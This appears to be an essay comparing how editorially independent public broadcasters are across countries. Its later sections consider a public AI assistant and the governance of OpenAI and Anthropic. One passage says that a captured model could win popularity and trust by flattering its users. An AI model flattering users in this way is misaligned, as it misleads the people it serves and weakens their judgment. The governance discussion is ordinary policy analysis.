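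Most state and public media organisations worldwide are not editorially independent. State Media Monitor's *Global Study* (2026), an annual count by the Media and Journalism Research Center, lists 588 of them in 168 jurisdictions. Governments, ruling parties or interests tied to them control 493, or 83.8%, and the other 95 are editorially independent. The count includes dictatorships and gives a small news agency the same weight as the BBC, so it isn't a forecast for a country like Norway. State Media Monitor (2025) put only 19 of the 606 outlets on the previous year's list in its top category, independent public media, and 13 of those were in Europe.

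### Four instruments of control

A government that wants friendlier news can appoint and dismiss the people who run the broadcaster, raise or cut its funding, rewrite the law that governs it, or set new terms when its charter expires. Ministers can also pressure editors directly.

Hanretty (2009) argues in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* that direct pressure works only because politicians have other forms of power over broadcasters. An editor can ignore an angry call from a minister who has no power over the editor's boss or budget.

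The usual protection against dismissal is a long fixed term that doesn't end with the parliament, together with a rule that nobody can remove the director over editorial policy. In Spain until 2006, the public television chief's term ended with each parliament, so every new government could pick its own. Funding is safer when a settlement lasts several years, rises automatically with prices, or follows the advice of independent experts, and the broadcaster's legal protections are safer when changing them takes more than a simple majority.

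Hanretty found that broadcasters were better at resisting pressure from politicians, such as phone calls, when they had written rules about their news, because a manager could answer a complaint by pointing to a rule or sending the matter to a committee. Biagio Agnes, who ran Italy's public broadcaster Rai in the 1980s, lacked such rules and complained, "Give me a document I can hold on to."

Pressure can also come from a broadcaster's own board. In September 2018 the chair of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, resigned after newspapers published an email in which he urged the managing director to get rid of a journalist the government disliked. He denied that ministers had asked him to do it, but he may have known what they wanted without being told.

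### Measuring actual independence

Formal independence is easy to read from a law, but actual independence is hard to observe because it depends on thousands of decisions in newsrooms. Hanretty borrowed a shortcut from research on central banks, which looks at how often the person at the top changes and whether the changes follow elections. The score combines two numbers:

TOR = 1 / (average number of years a chief executive stays)

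VUL = share of changes of government that bring a new chief executive within six months

I = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

If chief executives stay five years on average, and three of the last ten changes of government were followed within six months by a new chief executive, TOR is 0.2, VUL is 0.3 and the score is 0.75. Hanretty calculated scores for 36 broadcasters in democracies, using the careers of 266 chief executives.

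| Broadcaster | Score |
|---|---|
| SRG SSR, Switzerland | 0.96 |
| NRK, Norway | 0.93 |
| ABC, Australia | 0.91 |
| BBC, Britain | 0.89 |
| DR, Denmark | 0.89 |
| SVT, Sweden | 0.86 |
| CBC, Canada | 0.86 |
| TVP, Poland | 0.75 |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting, United States | 0.75 |
| TVE, Spain | 0.56 |
| Rai, Italy (1993–2004) | 0.42 |
| MTV, Hungary | 0.36 |

At Hungary's MTV, no director-general had ever served a full term, and six of the fourteen had lasted less than a year.

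The measure has weaknesses. Chief executives also retire, die or find better jobs. A docile one might keep the job for decades, although Hanretty found that only twelve of the 266 served more than twelve years. Most of those twelve began before television became a large industry. Some chief executives leave before they can be forced out. Three presidents of the American corporation resigned in the July before a close presidential election. These resignations shorten the average tenure, but VUL doesn't count them because they came before any change of government.

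Opinion polls gave the scores some support. About 42% of Britons and 38% of Danes believed their broadcaster was independent, while only 4.1% of Italians thought Rai stood outside politics. But some scores looked wrong when Hanretty studied the histories of six broadcasters. Rai's fell from 0.81 before 1993 to 0.42 afterwards, yet Rai had become more independent, because the parties lost much of their influence over hiring. Earlier directors had sometimes survived only because the parties couldn't agree on an alternative. The BBC and Denmark's DR have the same score, and both lost their directors-general soon after covering the Iraq war, but the BBC's left after a judicial inquiry, while DR's board acted alone. The index is more reliable for distinguishing Norway from Hungary than for ranking the broadcasters near the top.

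### How much does the law explain?

To test whether legal protection produces independence, Hanretty scored thirteen features of each broadcaster's legal position, such as who appoints the board, how long the director serves and whether a minister must approve borrowing. These were averaged into a number L between 0 and 1. The equation that fitted best was

I = −0.13 + 0.41 × L + 0.125 × ln(N) − 0.038 × ln(N) × P

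where N is newspaper circulation per thousand people in 1975, and P is 1 in formerly communist countries, where circulation figures were artificially high, and 0 elsewhere.

These factors explain a little over half of the variation between broadcasters. Legal protection ranged from 0.15 for the least protected broadcaster to 0.82 for the most protected, a difference that changes the predicted independence score by nearly 0.3, about the gap between Spain and Sweden. That is a large effect, but even going from no legal protection to full protection would raise the score by at most 0.41, which is less than Hanretty suggests in writing that full protection would take a broadcaster from negligible to almost total independence. The estimate is also imprecise. When Hanretty added measures of how polarised the parties were and how partisan the civil service was, neither had a clear effect, but the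 estimate for legal protection fell to 0.32 and could have been due to chance.

Hanretty thinks a large press helps keep broadcasters independent because it gives journalists shared professional habits, so politicians see less point in replacing one set of journalists with another. This is the weakest part of the explanation, because the six histories contain few examples of broadcasters copying rules from newspapers or news agencies.

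A bigger worry is that the politicians who write protective laws may be the ones who would leave a broadcaster alone anyway. Hanretty replied that laws are slow to change, and that most of the changes up to 2009 had placed tighter limits on politicians.

Spain has since tested that reply. A 2006 law gave the head of its public broadcaster a six-year term and required a two-thirds vote of the lower house to choose them. Hanretty predicted that the broadcaster's score would rise from 0.49 to 0.78. The change in L accounts for only about 0.12 of that rise, and the rest assumes that Spain would stop doing worse than its laws predicted. In 2012 a conservative government with an absolute majority changed the rule by decree to let an absolute majority choose when two-thirds couldn't agree. It soon installed a new president, and the news managers were then replaced. A Socialist-led government loosened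 the voting rules by decree again in 2024.

### Should parliament choose the board?

Hanretty studied the boards of six European broadcasters over several decades and found that, on average, 41.4% of members had a partisan background where parliament did most of the choosing, compared with 31.6% where the government did. Reformers often want parliament to choose the board because they expect that involving more parties will result in fewer partisan members, but Hanretty found the opposite.

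Parties in parliament find it easier to share out board seats than to agree on neutral people. After a 1975 reform gave parliament most of the seats on Rai's board, members fought along party lines at the first meeting over the order of the meeting, and the two Communists left the room. A single party rarely controls a board like this, but its members struggle to agree on appointments, which leaves jobs empty and the director weak.

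British governments, by contrast, long appointed political opponents to the BBC's board. Conservative governments appointed 22 politically active people to it, of whom eleven had worked for Labour and eight for the Conservatives.

Hanretty's test counts each board once a year, but boards change little from year to year, so the difference is less certain than it looks. The British result also depends on a custom of government restraint. A less restrained government could use the same power to appoint the whole board at once, and Hanretty advised against it for Italy. The evidence better supports long terms and strong protection against dismissal, especially for the chief executive, who mattered more than the board in most of the six histories.

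### When the news follows the government

Control of appointments matters to the public only if it changes the programmes. Italy is a clear test case because the parties had openly divided Rai's channels among themselves, and the government usually controlled the main one. In 2001 a centre-left government was replaced by the centre-right coalition of Silvio Berlusconi, who also owned the largest private television network.

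Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that public television news then moved to the right. They measured this by how much airtime news programmes gave politicians from each side, and used surveys to compare people's favourite programmes before and after. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch public channels, while left-leaning viewers switched from the main public channel, which had moved furthest, to another that the left still controlled.

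These choices undid a significant part of the change, but not all of it. In a hypothetical example, 60 of every 100 viewers watch the main channel, where the right gets 45% of political airtime, and 40 watch the left's channel, where it gets 35%. The average viewer then sees the right getting 41%. If the main channel raises the right's share to 60% and nobody switches, the average rises to 50%. If 12 viewers instead move to the left's channel, it rises only to 47%.

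Viewers could respond like this because the opposition controlled one of Rai's channels. If a broadcaster had only one newsroom, or a country only one public AI model, people's only alternatives would be private, and in Italy the prime minister owned the largest of those. The study covers a single change of government, but unlike a turnover score, it links who holds power to what appeared on screen.

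### The BBC between charters

The BBC has no permanent legal existence. A royal charter sets out its purposes and how it is run, and the present one expires at the end of 2027. Ministers negotiate each new charter and the monarch grants it, without an act of Parliament. Ministers also fill five of the board's 14 seats, including the chair's, and the board appoints the director-general.

Until 2017, separate bodies oversaw and managed the BBC. A single board now does both jobs, which brings the government's appointees closer to editorial decisions. Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government chose as chair, resigned in 2023. An inquiry found that when he applied he hadn't disclosed his role in connecting a senior official with a man who wanted to help Johnson with his personal finances.

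In November 2025 the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned after a leaked memo criticised, among other things, the way a documentary had edited a speech by Donald Trump. Born and Lewis, in *Public service media*, a collection of British Academy policy briefs, describe a public debate about whether political appointees on the board had pushed the two out. The editing error was real, so the case doesn't prove interference. But people would have had much less reason to suspect it if politicians hadn't appointed any of the board's members.

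Funding has given governments more power over the BBC than appointments have. The BBC depends mainly on a licence fee, which households pay to watch live television, and the government sets the price. In 2010 ministers froze the fee for six years and made the BBC pay for the World Service, which the Foreign Office had funded. In 2015 they made the BBC take on the cost of free licences for people over 75, and in 2022 they froze the fee for two more years. Born and Lewis cite an estimate that public funding for the BBC's services in Britain has fallen by 38% in real terms since 2010.

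Governments could make these cuts without mentioning news coverage, because they had other motives, such as easing household bills and reducing public spending. Hanretty's histories show little sign that governments used money to punish coverage, but they end before the cuts. Even without threats, a broadcaster has reason to be careful when it must negotiate its income every few years with the people it reports on.

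The review before the next charter raises both questions. The government published its proposals for consultation in December 2025 and received more than 110,000 responses, according to British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*, a page by campaigners who want the BBC to be permanent. Its final plans are due in a White Paper. In September 2026 a House of Lords committee told the culture secretary that any new duties must come with money or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere, according to UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026). Two weeks later a committee of MPs warned of "managed decline" as fewer people pay the licence fee, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026).

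One way to make up the BBC's lost income is to charge the licence fee to people who only watch streaming services. The consultancy Ampere Analysis estimated that this could raise another £1.6 billion a year, Priestley (2026) reports in *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*. That is more than the £1.3 billion, in real terms, by which annual licence fee income fell between 2012/13 and 2023/24. By early December the issue had become a political row, and PoliticsHome's *Government Handling of BBC Funding Story Is “Mind Boggling”, Says Ex-Culture Minister* (2026) reports that Ed Vaizey, a former culture minister, was "open-mouthed" at how the government had ended up on the defensive.

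Born and Lewis worry more about the process than about any particular plan. They write that, under the present rules, what the BBC has built over a century could disappear within one parliamentary term.

### Who controls the money?

Most comparable countries have given up the licence fee, and the British Academy briefs compare what replaced it.

| Funding model | Example | Who decides the amount | Main weakness |
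|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | Britain | The government, every few years | Fewer households pay as viewing moves online |
| Household levy | Germany | Experts recommend, the 16 states approve | A state can refuse |
| Tax paid into a separate fund | Finland | Parliament | Governments can still apply pressure indirectly |
| General taxation | Norway, Denmark | Parliament | The broadcaster competes with other spending |
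| State budget plus levies on media and telecom companies | Spain | The government, partly company revenues | Income can swing with the industry |
| Grant from parliament | Canada, Australia | Parliament, on the government's proposal | A new majority can cut it quickly |

Germany goes furthest in keeping politicians from deciding how much funding broadcasters get. Broadcasters estimate what they need for four years, an expert commission checks the estimates and recommends a levy, and the states ratify it. In 2020 one state, Saxony-Anhalt, refused to approve an increase of 86 cents a month. The increase took effect only because the Constitutional Court overruled the state the following year, on the ground that the constitution protects the broadcasters' funding.

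Finland's separate fund stops ministers from spending the broadcaster's money on something else. Born and Lewis call it the most robust of the Nordic arrangements, but their contributors warn that governments can still squeeze broadcasters indirectly. Changing the funding system can also expose a broadcaster to cuts. When Denmark's government abolished the licence fee in 2018, it also cut DR's budget by about 20% over five years, and DR closed channels and laid off staff. Swedish broadcasters' funding, by contrast, has routinely risen by 2% a year.

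Spain phased out advertising on its public broadcaster so that it wouldn't chase ratings, and partly replaced the income with levies on commercial broadcasters, streaming platforms and telecom companies. Some of that income would be lost if foreign platforms moved their operations abroad. The levies also give private rivals a direct interest in keeping the public broadcaster small.

In Australia and Canada, the public broadcaster's budget is an ordinary issue in party politics. On the eve of Australia's 2013 election, Tony Abbott promised not to cut the ABC's funding, and his government cut it the next year. Canada's Conservatives campaigned in 2025 on ending funding for the CBC's English-language service, but they lost the election.

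Secure funding seems to protect a broadcaster's size more reliably than its independence, so we shouldn't expect too much from any of these models. Canada and Australia use parliamentary grants, which Hanretty's legal index rates as the weakest form of funding, yet their broadcasters scored 0.86 and 0.91 for independence. Rai, which had a licence fee, scored 0.42 after 1993.

### Hungary and Poland

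Most protections depend on the government obeying the broadcasting law or finding it hard to change. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite both the law and the constitution. It set up a new media regulator and filled the ruling council with its own nominees for nine-year terms. Long terms are supposed to protect a broadcaster from the next government, but these made it harder for the next government to replace Fidesz's appointees. Fidesz also merged the staff and budgets of public television, radio and the national news agency into one organisation, MTVA.

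Mérték, a Hungarian media research group, estimates in *The Repression of Independent Media in Hungary, 2010-2025* (2026) that Fidesz came to control about 80% of the country's media, directly or indirectly. Mérték (2025) reported that public media followed the government's messages without reservation in 2024. The table above shows that Hungarian public television was weak before Orbán's 2010 victory, so the broadcaster he captured had never had much independence.

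In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won a constitutional majority of its own. Its media bill proposed to break up MTVA, make the news agency separate again, and create an oversight committee of independent journalists and equal numbers of government and opposition members, according to InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026). The bill also removed all the existing heads and put the culture minister in temporary charge until open competitions could fill their jobs. Parliament passed it on 23 June by 145 votes to 39, according to Teraz.sk's *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií* (2026), and the old managers' terms ended four days later.

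In early July, Hungary's main public channel suspended programming for nearly four hours and displayed an apology for the untrustworthy information it had broadcast, according to The Munich Eye's *Hungary Initiates Major Overhaul of Public Media with Broadcast Suspension*. Orbán called the suspension despotic and told people to follow private media close to his side, according to Јаковљевић (2026), in *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма*.

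Magyar's government used Fidesz's method, a law that ended everyone's term at once, and it is hard to see how else it could have replaced managers whom the old law protected. Hungary has also tried equal seats for the opposition before. Fidesz's 2010 law gave opposition parties half of the seats that parliament filled on the board overseeing public media, but the regulator's all-Fidesz council named the chair and one other member, which gave Fidesz a majority. Much will therefore depend on who chooses the independent journalists on the new committee. Hanretty's evidence suggests that an evenly split board may be quarrelsome and slow. That is probably still an improvement after sixteen years of one-party control, provided the committee can also refuse requests from a Tisza minister.

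Poland's new government tried to do the same thing without the votes. The nationalist conservative party Law and Justice won power there in 2015 and within weeks passed a law that ended the terms of the managers of public television and radio and let the treasury minister name their successors. Jacek Kurski, a former politician from the party, took over the television company, TVP, and a new council with a Law and Justice majority later took over appointments. International observers of the 2020 presidential election concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign vehicle for the incumbent, Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice.

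When Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023, President Duda could veto any new media law. The culture minister therefore treated TVP, public radio and the state news agency as ordinary state-owned companies and dismissed their boards under company law. TVP's news channel went off the air, and Law and Justice politicians occupied its offices. After Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the minister put the companies into liquidation. This procedure is meant for closing a company, but they kept broadcasting under new management.

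The government relied on a 2016 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which had found that Law and Justice's new appointment system wrongly bypassed the broadcasting regulator named in the constitution. The government argued that if that system was invalid, the minister could act as the owner. Critics replied that the ruling returned the power of appointment to the regulator, not the minister. Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a critic of public television under Law and Justice, also had serious legal doubts. The Tribunal ruled against the liquidation in January 2024, but the government disregarded the decision because Law and Justice had packed the court. Ordinary courts disagreed about whether to register the new managers.

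TVP's news became less one-sided, but its independence still depended on the goodwill of a minister. The Polish case also set a precedent for later governments, which could call the broadcaster captured and use their power as shareholder to dismiss its managers. But waiting for a president who would sign a new law would have meant publicly funding a party's propaganda channel for at least another year and a half.

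### The United States

American public broadcasting had unusually strong protection against editorial orders. Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private non-profit that passed federal money to local stations and programme makers. The law barred federal officials from controlling their output and allowed no party more than a bare majority on the corporation's board. Since the 1970s Congress had also approved the money two years in advance, so that a majority angered by a programme couldn't cut funding straight away.

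In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to stop funding NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. NPR sued, arguing that the order punished it for its journalism. In July Congress made the order largely irrelevant by taking back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The procedure it used needed only a simple majority, and the Senate vote was 51 to 48. Supporters of the cut also argued that taxpayers shouldn't fund news when they have so many other sources, an objection that applies whether or not NPR is biased.

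The corporation began to shut down within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. NPR received about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government, while PBS received about 15%. PBS cut its budget by about a fifth. Some rural stations had relied on federal money for at least half of their income. Foundations set up an emergency fund for the stations at greatest risk, though other stations announced closures or dropped national programmes.

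The ban on editorial control worked in the sense that no official ever took over a newsroom, but it didn't require Congress to keep funding the stations. The stations that coped best were those whose listeners and local donors already covered most of their costs. A frontier AI developer with bills in the billions could hardly raise its budget that way.

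## Do people end up better served by public broadcasters than by commercial ones?

A broadcaster can be free of ministers' control and still leave its viewers no better informed than a commercial channel would. The usual argument for public funding is that commercial channels depend on advertisers, who have little interest in budget debates or foreign wars. If that is right, people who watch public news should know more about current affairs than people who watch commercial news.

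### Who learns more from the news?

Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Auntie Knows Best?*, using 2010 online surveys of about 750 to 1,200 people in each of six countries. (Auntie is a British nickname for the BBC.) Respondents answered 10 to 16 multiple-choice questions on hard news, such as Angela Merkel's job or the Copenhagen climate summit, and soft news, such as why the golfer Tiger Woods had stopped playing.

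People who already follow politics tend to choose public news, so its viewers would score well even if it taught them nothing. Soroka and colleagues tried to remove this effect by matching similar people. From each person's age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio, they estimated the chance that the person watched public news at least five days a week. They then compared each regular viewer with people who had nearly the same estimated chance but watched less often:

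effect = average of (a regular viewer's score − the average score of that viewer's matches)

Suppose two people each have an estimated 70% chance of being a regular viewer, but only one is. If the regular viewer scores higher, age and education are unlikely to be the reason. The researchers made the same comparison for commercial news. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary within a country. An effect of 0.47 would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 68% of it.

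| Country | Effect of regularly watching public news | Effect of regularly watching commercial news |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Japan | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Britain | 0.31 | −0.30 |
| Canada | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| South Korea | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Italy | −0.11 | 0.14 |

The top four effects of public news are positive and too large to put down to chance. In Italy and South Korea, public news had no clear effect. Commercial channels had no general advantage on soft news questions, and in Britain regular BBC viewers did better on those too.

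In Britain, regular viewers of ITV, the main commercial channel, knew less than similar people who watched it less. It is hard to see how watching ITV could cause this. More likely, its regular viewers differ in some way that the survey didn't record, and the same differences could make the BBC's effect on knowledge look larger than it is. Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that matching removes only some of the self-selection. When they used an ordinary regression instead, the benefit of public broadcasting disappeared in Canada but remained in Norway, Japan and Britain.

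They think only surveys that follow people as they change their source of news could settle the question. One study they describe followed Norwegian voters over time and found no evidence that the public broadcaster, NRK, taught them more than commercial news did, yet Norway has the largest effect in the table. Another study, of 35 countries, found gains from public broadcasting only among people who knew little to begin with.

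Public news had the largest advantage over commercial news in Britain and Norway, whose public broadcasters had the strongest legal independence on Hanretty's index. Italy's Rai had the weakest. The advantage also tended to be larger where public broadcasters got most of their income from public funds and had large audiences. Six countries are too few to separate these explanations, and Hanretty's index didn't cover South Korea.

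Britain's Channel 4 is publicly owned but funded mainly by advertising, and its effect, 0.08, fell between those of the BBC and ITV. Only 141 people in the survey watched it regularly, so the true effect could be zero. But if the ranking is right, a channel's funding matters as well as its ownership.

### Why state ownership looks harmful across the world

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It identifies who owned the five largest daily newspapers and five largest television stations in each of 97 countries at the end of 1999. On average, the state controlled 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations.

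Djankov and colleagues tested two theories of why governments own media. In the first, a well-meaning government owns media because private firms would supply too little information or serve the rich. In the second, politicians own media to stay in power. Among countries with similar incomes, school enrolment, levels of autocracy and state ownership in the rest of the economy, those where the state owned more of the press had fewer political rights and civil liberties and more corruption. Autocratic governments also owned more media of every kind. The researchers concluded that the evidence supported the second theory, and they could find no benefit from state ownership.

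Their definition of state ownership, which covers both the BBC and a station run by Myanmar's military, explains much of the difference from Soroka and colleagues' findings. Under that definition, state-owned broadcasters had 89% of the television audience in Switzerland and 96% in Russia, yet the Swiss broadcaster scores highest on Hanretty's measure of actual independence.

Government-controlled outlets outnumber independent ones, so an average across both mostly reflects the controlled ones. In the 2026 State Media Monitor count, about 16 in every 100 state and public media organisations were independent. If each independent broadcaster raised its country's political freedom score by 2 points and each controlled one lowered it by 3, the average effect would be (16 × 2 − 84 × 3) / 100 = −2.2, even though every independent broadcaster did some good.

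The strongest results also concern newspapers, and no government in Western Europe or the Americas owned one of the top five, so those results include no equivalent of the BBC. Public-service broadcasters appear only in the television figures, where the links with political freedom and corruption were mostly too weak to rule out chance. The two studies can both be right, because Soroka and colleagues compared viewers of mostly independent broadcasters with other people in the same country, while Djankov and colleagues compared countries and grouped all state outlets together.

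Djankov and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also found that life expectancy was almost ten years lower in countries where the state owned all the leading newspapers than in similar countries where it owned none. The gap was about the same for television. Newspapers and television can affect health, for example by exposing a famine, but ten years is far too much to attribute to them. Something else about these countries probably explains much of the gap.

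One account of an election in Ukraine shows that private ownership doesn't guarantee fair coverage either. Election monitors measured what share of its coverage each television channel gave the sitting president, and how much of that was favourable.

| Channel | Owner | Share of election coverage about the president | Favourable share of that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | The state | 51% | 75% |
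| Inter | Private, with a senior politician as one of three shareholders | 48.5% | 73% |
| 1+1 | Mostly private and foreign, with a non-voting state stake | 34% | 50% |
| STB | Private | 23% | 40% |

Inter was almost as one-sided as the state channel. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's argument that politicians can get favours from companies they don't own.

Djankov and colleagues also found worse outcomes where the state owned both newspapers and television than where it owned only one. They suggest that a private press checks state television. That favours a public AI developer alongside private labs over a state monopoly.

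### Public money and healthy democracies

Researchers who leave out most state-controlled media get very different results. In *Funding Democracy*, Neff and Pickard (2021) compared 33 democracies using the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. Public media received about $115 a head in Norway, $129 in Britain and $10 in the United States, adjusted for price differences. Countries that spent more on public media tended to be healthier democracies, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

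But the correlation between democracy and income per head was almost as high, at 0.73, and rich countries can afford better broadcasters. Neff and Pickard's figures are enough for a rough check of how much income explains. Looking only at the public part of the funding, its correlation with democracy is 0.68 and its correlation with income is 0.69. The standard formula for a correlation that holds income constant gives

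(0.68 − 0.73 × 0.69) / √((1 − 0.73²) × (1 − 0.69²)) ≈ 0.36

About half of the link remains, and with only 33 countries it is barely distinguishable from chance. It is also unclear whether public media funding strengthens democracy or the reverse. Neff and Pickard describe public media and democracy as strengthening each other, and don't claim that funding comes first. The democracy index also includes media freedom, so part of the link comes from how democracy is measured.

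They also looked at five rules meant to protect broadcasters. Only funding settled for several years at a time was clearly linked to the overall democracy score. Just seven of the countries had such funding, all of them rich, and this test didn't adjust for income.

### What the public thinks

Only 37% of people surveyed in 48 markets trusted the news in 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026), from the university's journalism research centre, the Reuters Institute, reports that 37% of people surveyed in 26 countries thought public service news had a positive effect on life in their country and 22% a negative one. The net score (positive minus negative) ranged from +48 in Norway to −23 in Serbia, and was close to zero in Britain.

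The survey recorded whether people placed themselves on the left or the right, not which party they supported. In Britain the net score was +18 on the left and −36 on the right. Finland also had a wide gap, but scores were positive on both sides, at +63 on the left and +18 on the right. The United States was the most divided country. In Italy, where critics accuse the government of tightening its control over Rai, people on the left were more hostile than those on the right, with a net score of −20.

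Among people with a negative view of public news, 71% objected to influence by politicians or other interests. Sweden, Australia and the United States were the only countries where a majority of even those with a positive view said it was free of commercial or political influence. Independence evidently doesn't convince everyone, since Britain's right is so hostile to public news even though the BBC scores well on Hanretty's measure of independence.

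These opinions are weak evidence of whether public news serves people well. Among people who used BBC news, 39% thought public news was good for the country, compared with 14% of those who didn't. Using it may have persuaded them, or they may have used it because they already approved.

### Do public broadcasters crowd out private news?

Commercial media companies often complain that public broadcasters give away what commercial companies have to sell. If readers can get high-quality news free from the BBC, fewer of them will pay for a newspaper's website, and the newspaper will employ fewer reporters. The public could then get less news overall, even if the BBC's own news was excellent.

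The Reuters Institute found that people who approved of public news were twice as likely to pay for online news as those who disapproved. This doesn't prove that public news leaves commercial rivals unharmed, because people who care about news probably use more of every kind, and some might have bought a second subscription if the public service hadn't existed. Even critics of public news were not very worried about such harm, though readers have little reason to notice it.

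American television provides some evidence against the charge that public broadcasters stop commercial channels from covering serious news. Public channels there attract only about 2% of viewers, so they can hardly have that effect. Yet Soroka and colleagues report that *World News*, one of the main commercial bulletins, carried less than two minutes of international affairs a day. Newspapers have a stronger complaint than commercial television, because a free public website competes directly with their paid ones. Neff and Pickard note that Germany restricts how far its public broadcasters can compete with publishers, while public media in Britain and New Zealand have moved into local news as newspapers retreat.

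The 2025 cuts to American public broadcasting could provide a better test. If public stations were crowding out private news, commercial outlets should hire more reporters in places that lose a public station than in similar places that keep one.

A free public AI assistant would probably compete with private labs much as a public news website competes with newspapers, because labs and newspapers both sell subscriptions. Merlevede and Muylle's tentative finding about private firms that compete with prominent state firms is some reason to take the risk seriously.

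### What a public AI assistant would have to show

A public developer that claimed to serve people better would have to show that its users understood more, or made better decisions, than similar people who used private assistants. Popularity and trust would not be enough, because a captured model that flattered its users could have both.

A public AI assistant may have a harder time outdoing private ones than public broadcasters had outdoing commercial channels. Commercial channels leave out much of the hard news, but a private assistant will explain a foreign war to anyone who asks. A public assistant's advantage would have to come from something else, such as stating uncertainty more often or having no incentive to prolong conversations.

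A public assistant may also lack one of public television's main strengths, which is informing people who have little interest in politics. Soroka and colleagues cite research showing that such people remain fairly well informed in European countries with strong public broadcasters, while uninterested Americans know very little. The likely reason is that the Europeans come across the news while waiting for another programme. People who never ask an assistant about politics won't learn about it from the assistant.

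The developer could avoid Soroka and colleagues' main difficulty by running an experiment. Researchers would recruit people willing to use any assistant, randomly assign each person the public one or a private one, and test everyone beforehand and after six months. The tests could cover current affairs and practical matters, such as whether people had claimed a benefit they were entitled to. Separate tests would have to check the assistant for political slant.

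The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The other numbers give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect an effect of 0.1, less than half the size of Canada's in the table above, each group would need about 1,570 people. If half of the people in each group ignored their assistant and used something else, the average effect would shrink to about 0.05 and each group would need about 6,270. Either number is small for a service with millions of users.

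The results should be reported separately for people with little interest in politics, because the study of 35 countries found that only the least informed gained from public broadcasting. Someone other than the developer would also have to write the questions and keep them secret, so that the developer couldn't train the model on the answers.

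## How accountable are today's private labs?

A public AI assistant would have to do better than the assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike ordinary companies, both have written a public mission into their legal documents and given power over the business to people who are supposed to care about more than its profits. A fair comparison requires testing these arrangements as strictly as the earlier sections tested state firms and broadcasters.

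Private labs look strongest on efficiency. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of its share prospectus. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, so a fall in demand could quickly undo these gains. In June, OpenAI was still spending more than it earned, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). When a lab wastes money, its investors bear the loss unless a government steps in.

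On the other three questions, the answer depends on who can overrule whom.

### A legal duty that few people can enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh their public purpose alongside their shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

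The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors, Gadinis told the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026).

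The duty to balance profit against public benefit constrains directors less when they would rather favor profit. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so being harmed by the company's models doesn't give someone that right. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it can choose its own measures and doesn't need an outsider to check them.

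A stock-market listing widens the group of people who can sue. In an unlisted company, the shareholders bringing a case must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected, 2% would have been $30 billion, so thousands of investors could now bring a case that only a few very large ones could have brought before. They would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had acted unreasonably, and they would probably sue over lost profits more often than over safety.

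### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

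The board was formally independent, but it couldn't use its main power and survive. This looks like capture, because many of the employees who revolted had a financial interest in the company, as did the investors. But the board had given staff little explanation for its decision, and overturning it may have corrected a mistake.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. It also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

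Day to day, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The committee can therefore block a release only after Altman or his designee has approved it. Most of the Foundation's directors would also have a say in the business, because many of them sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

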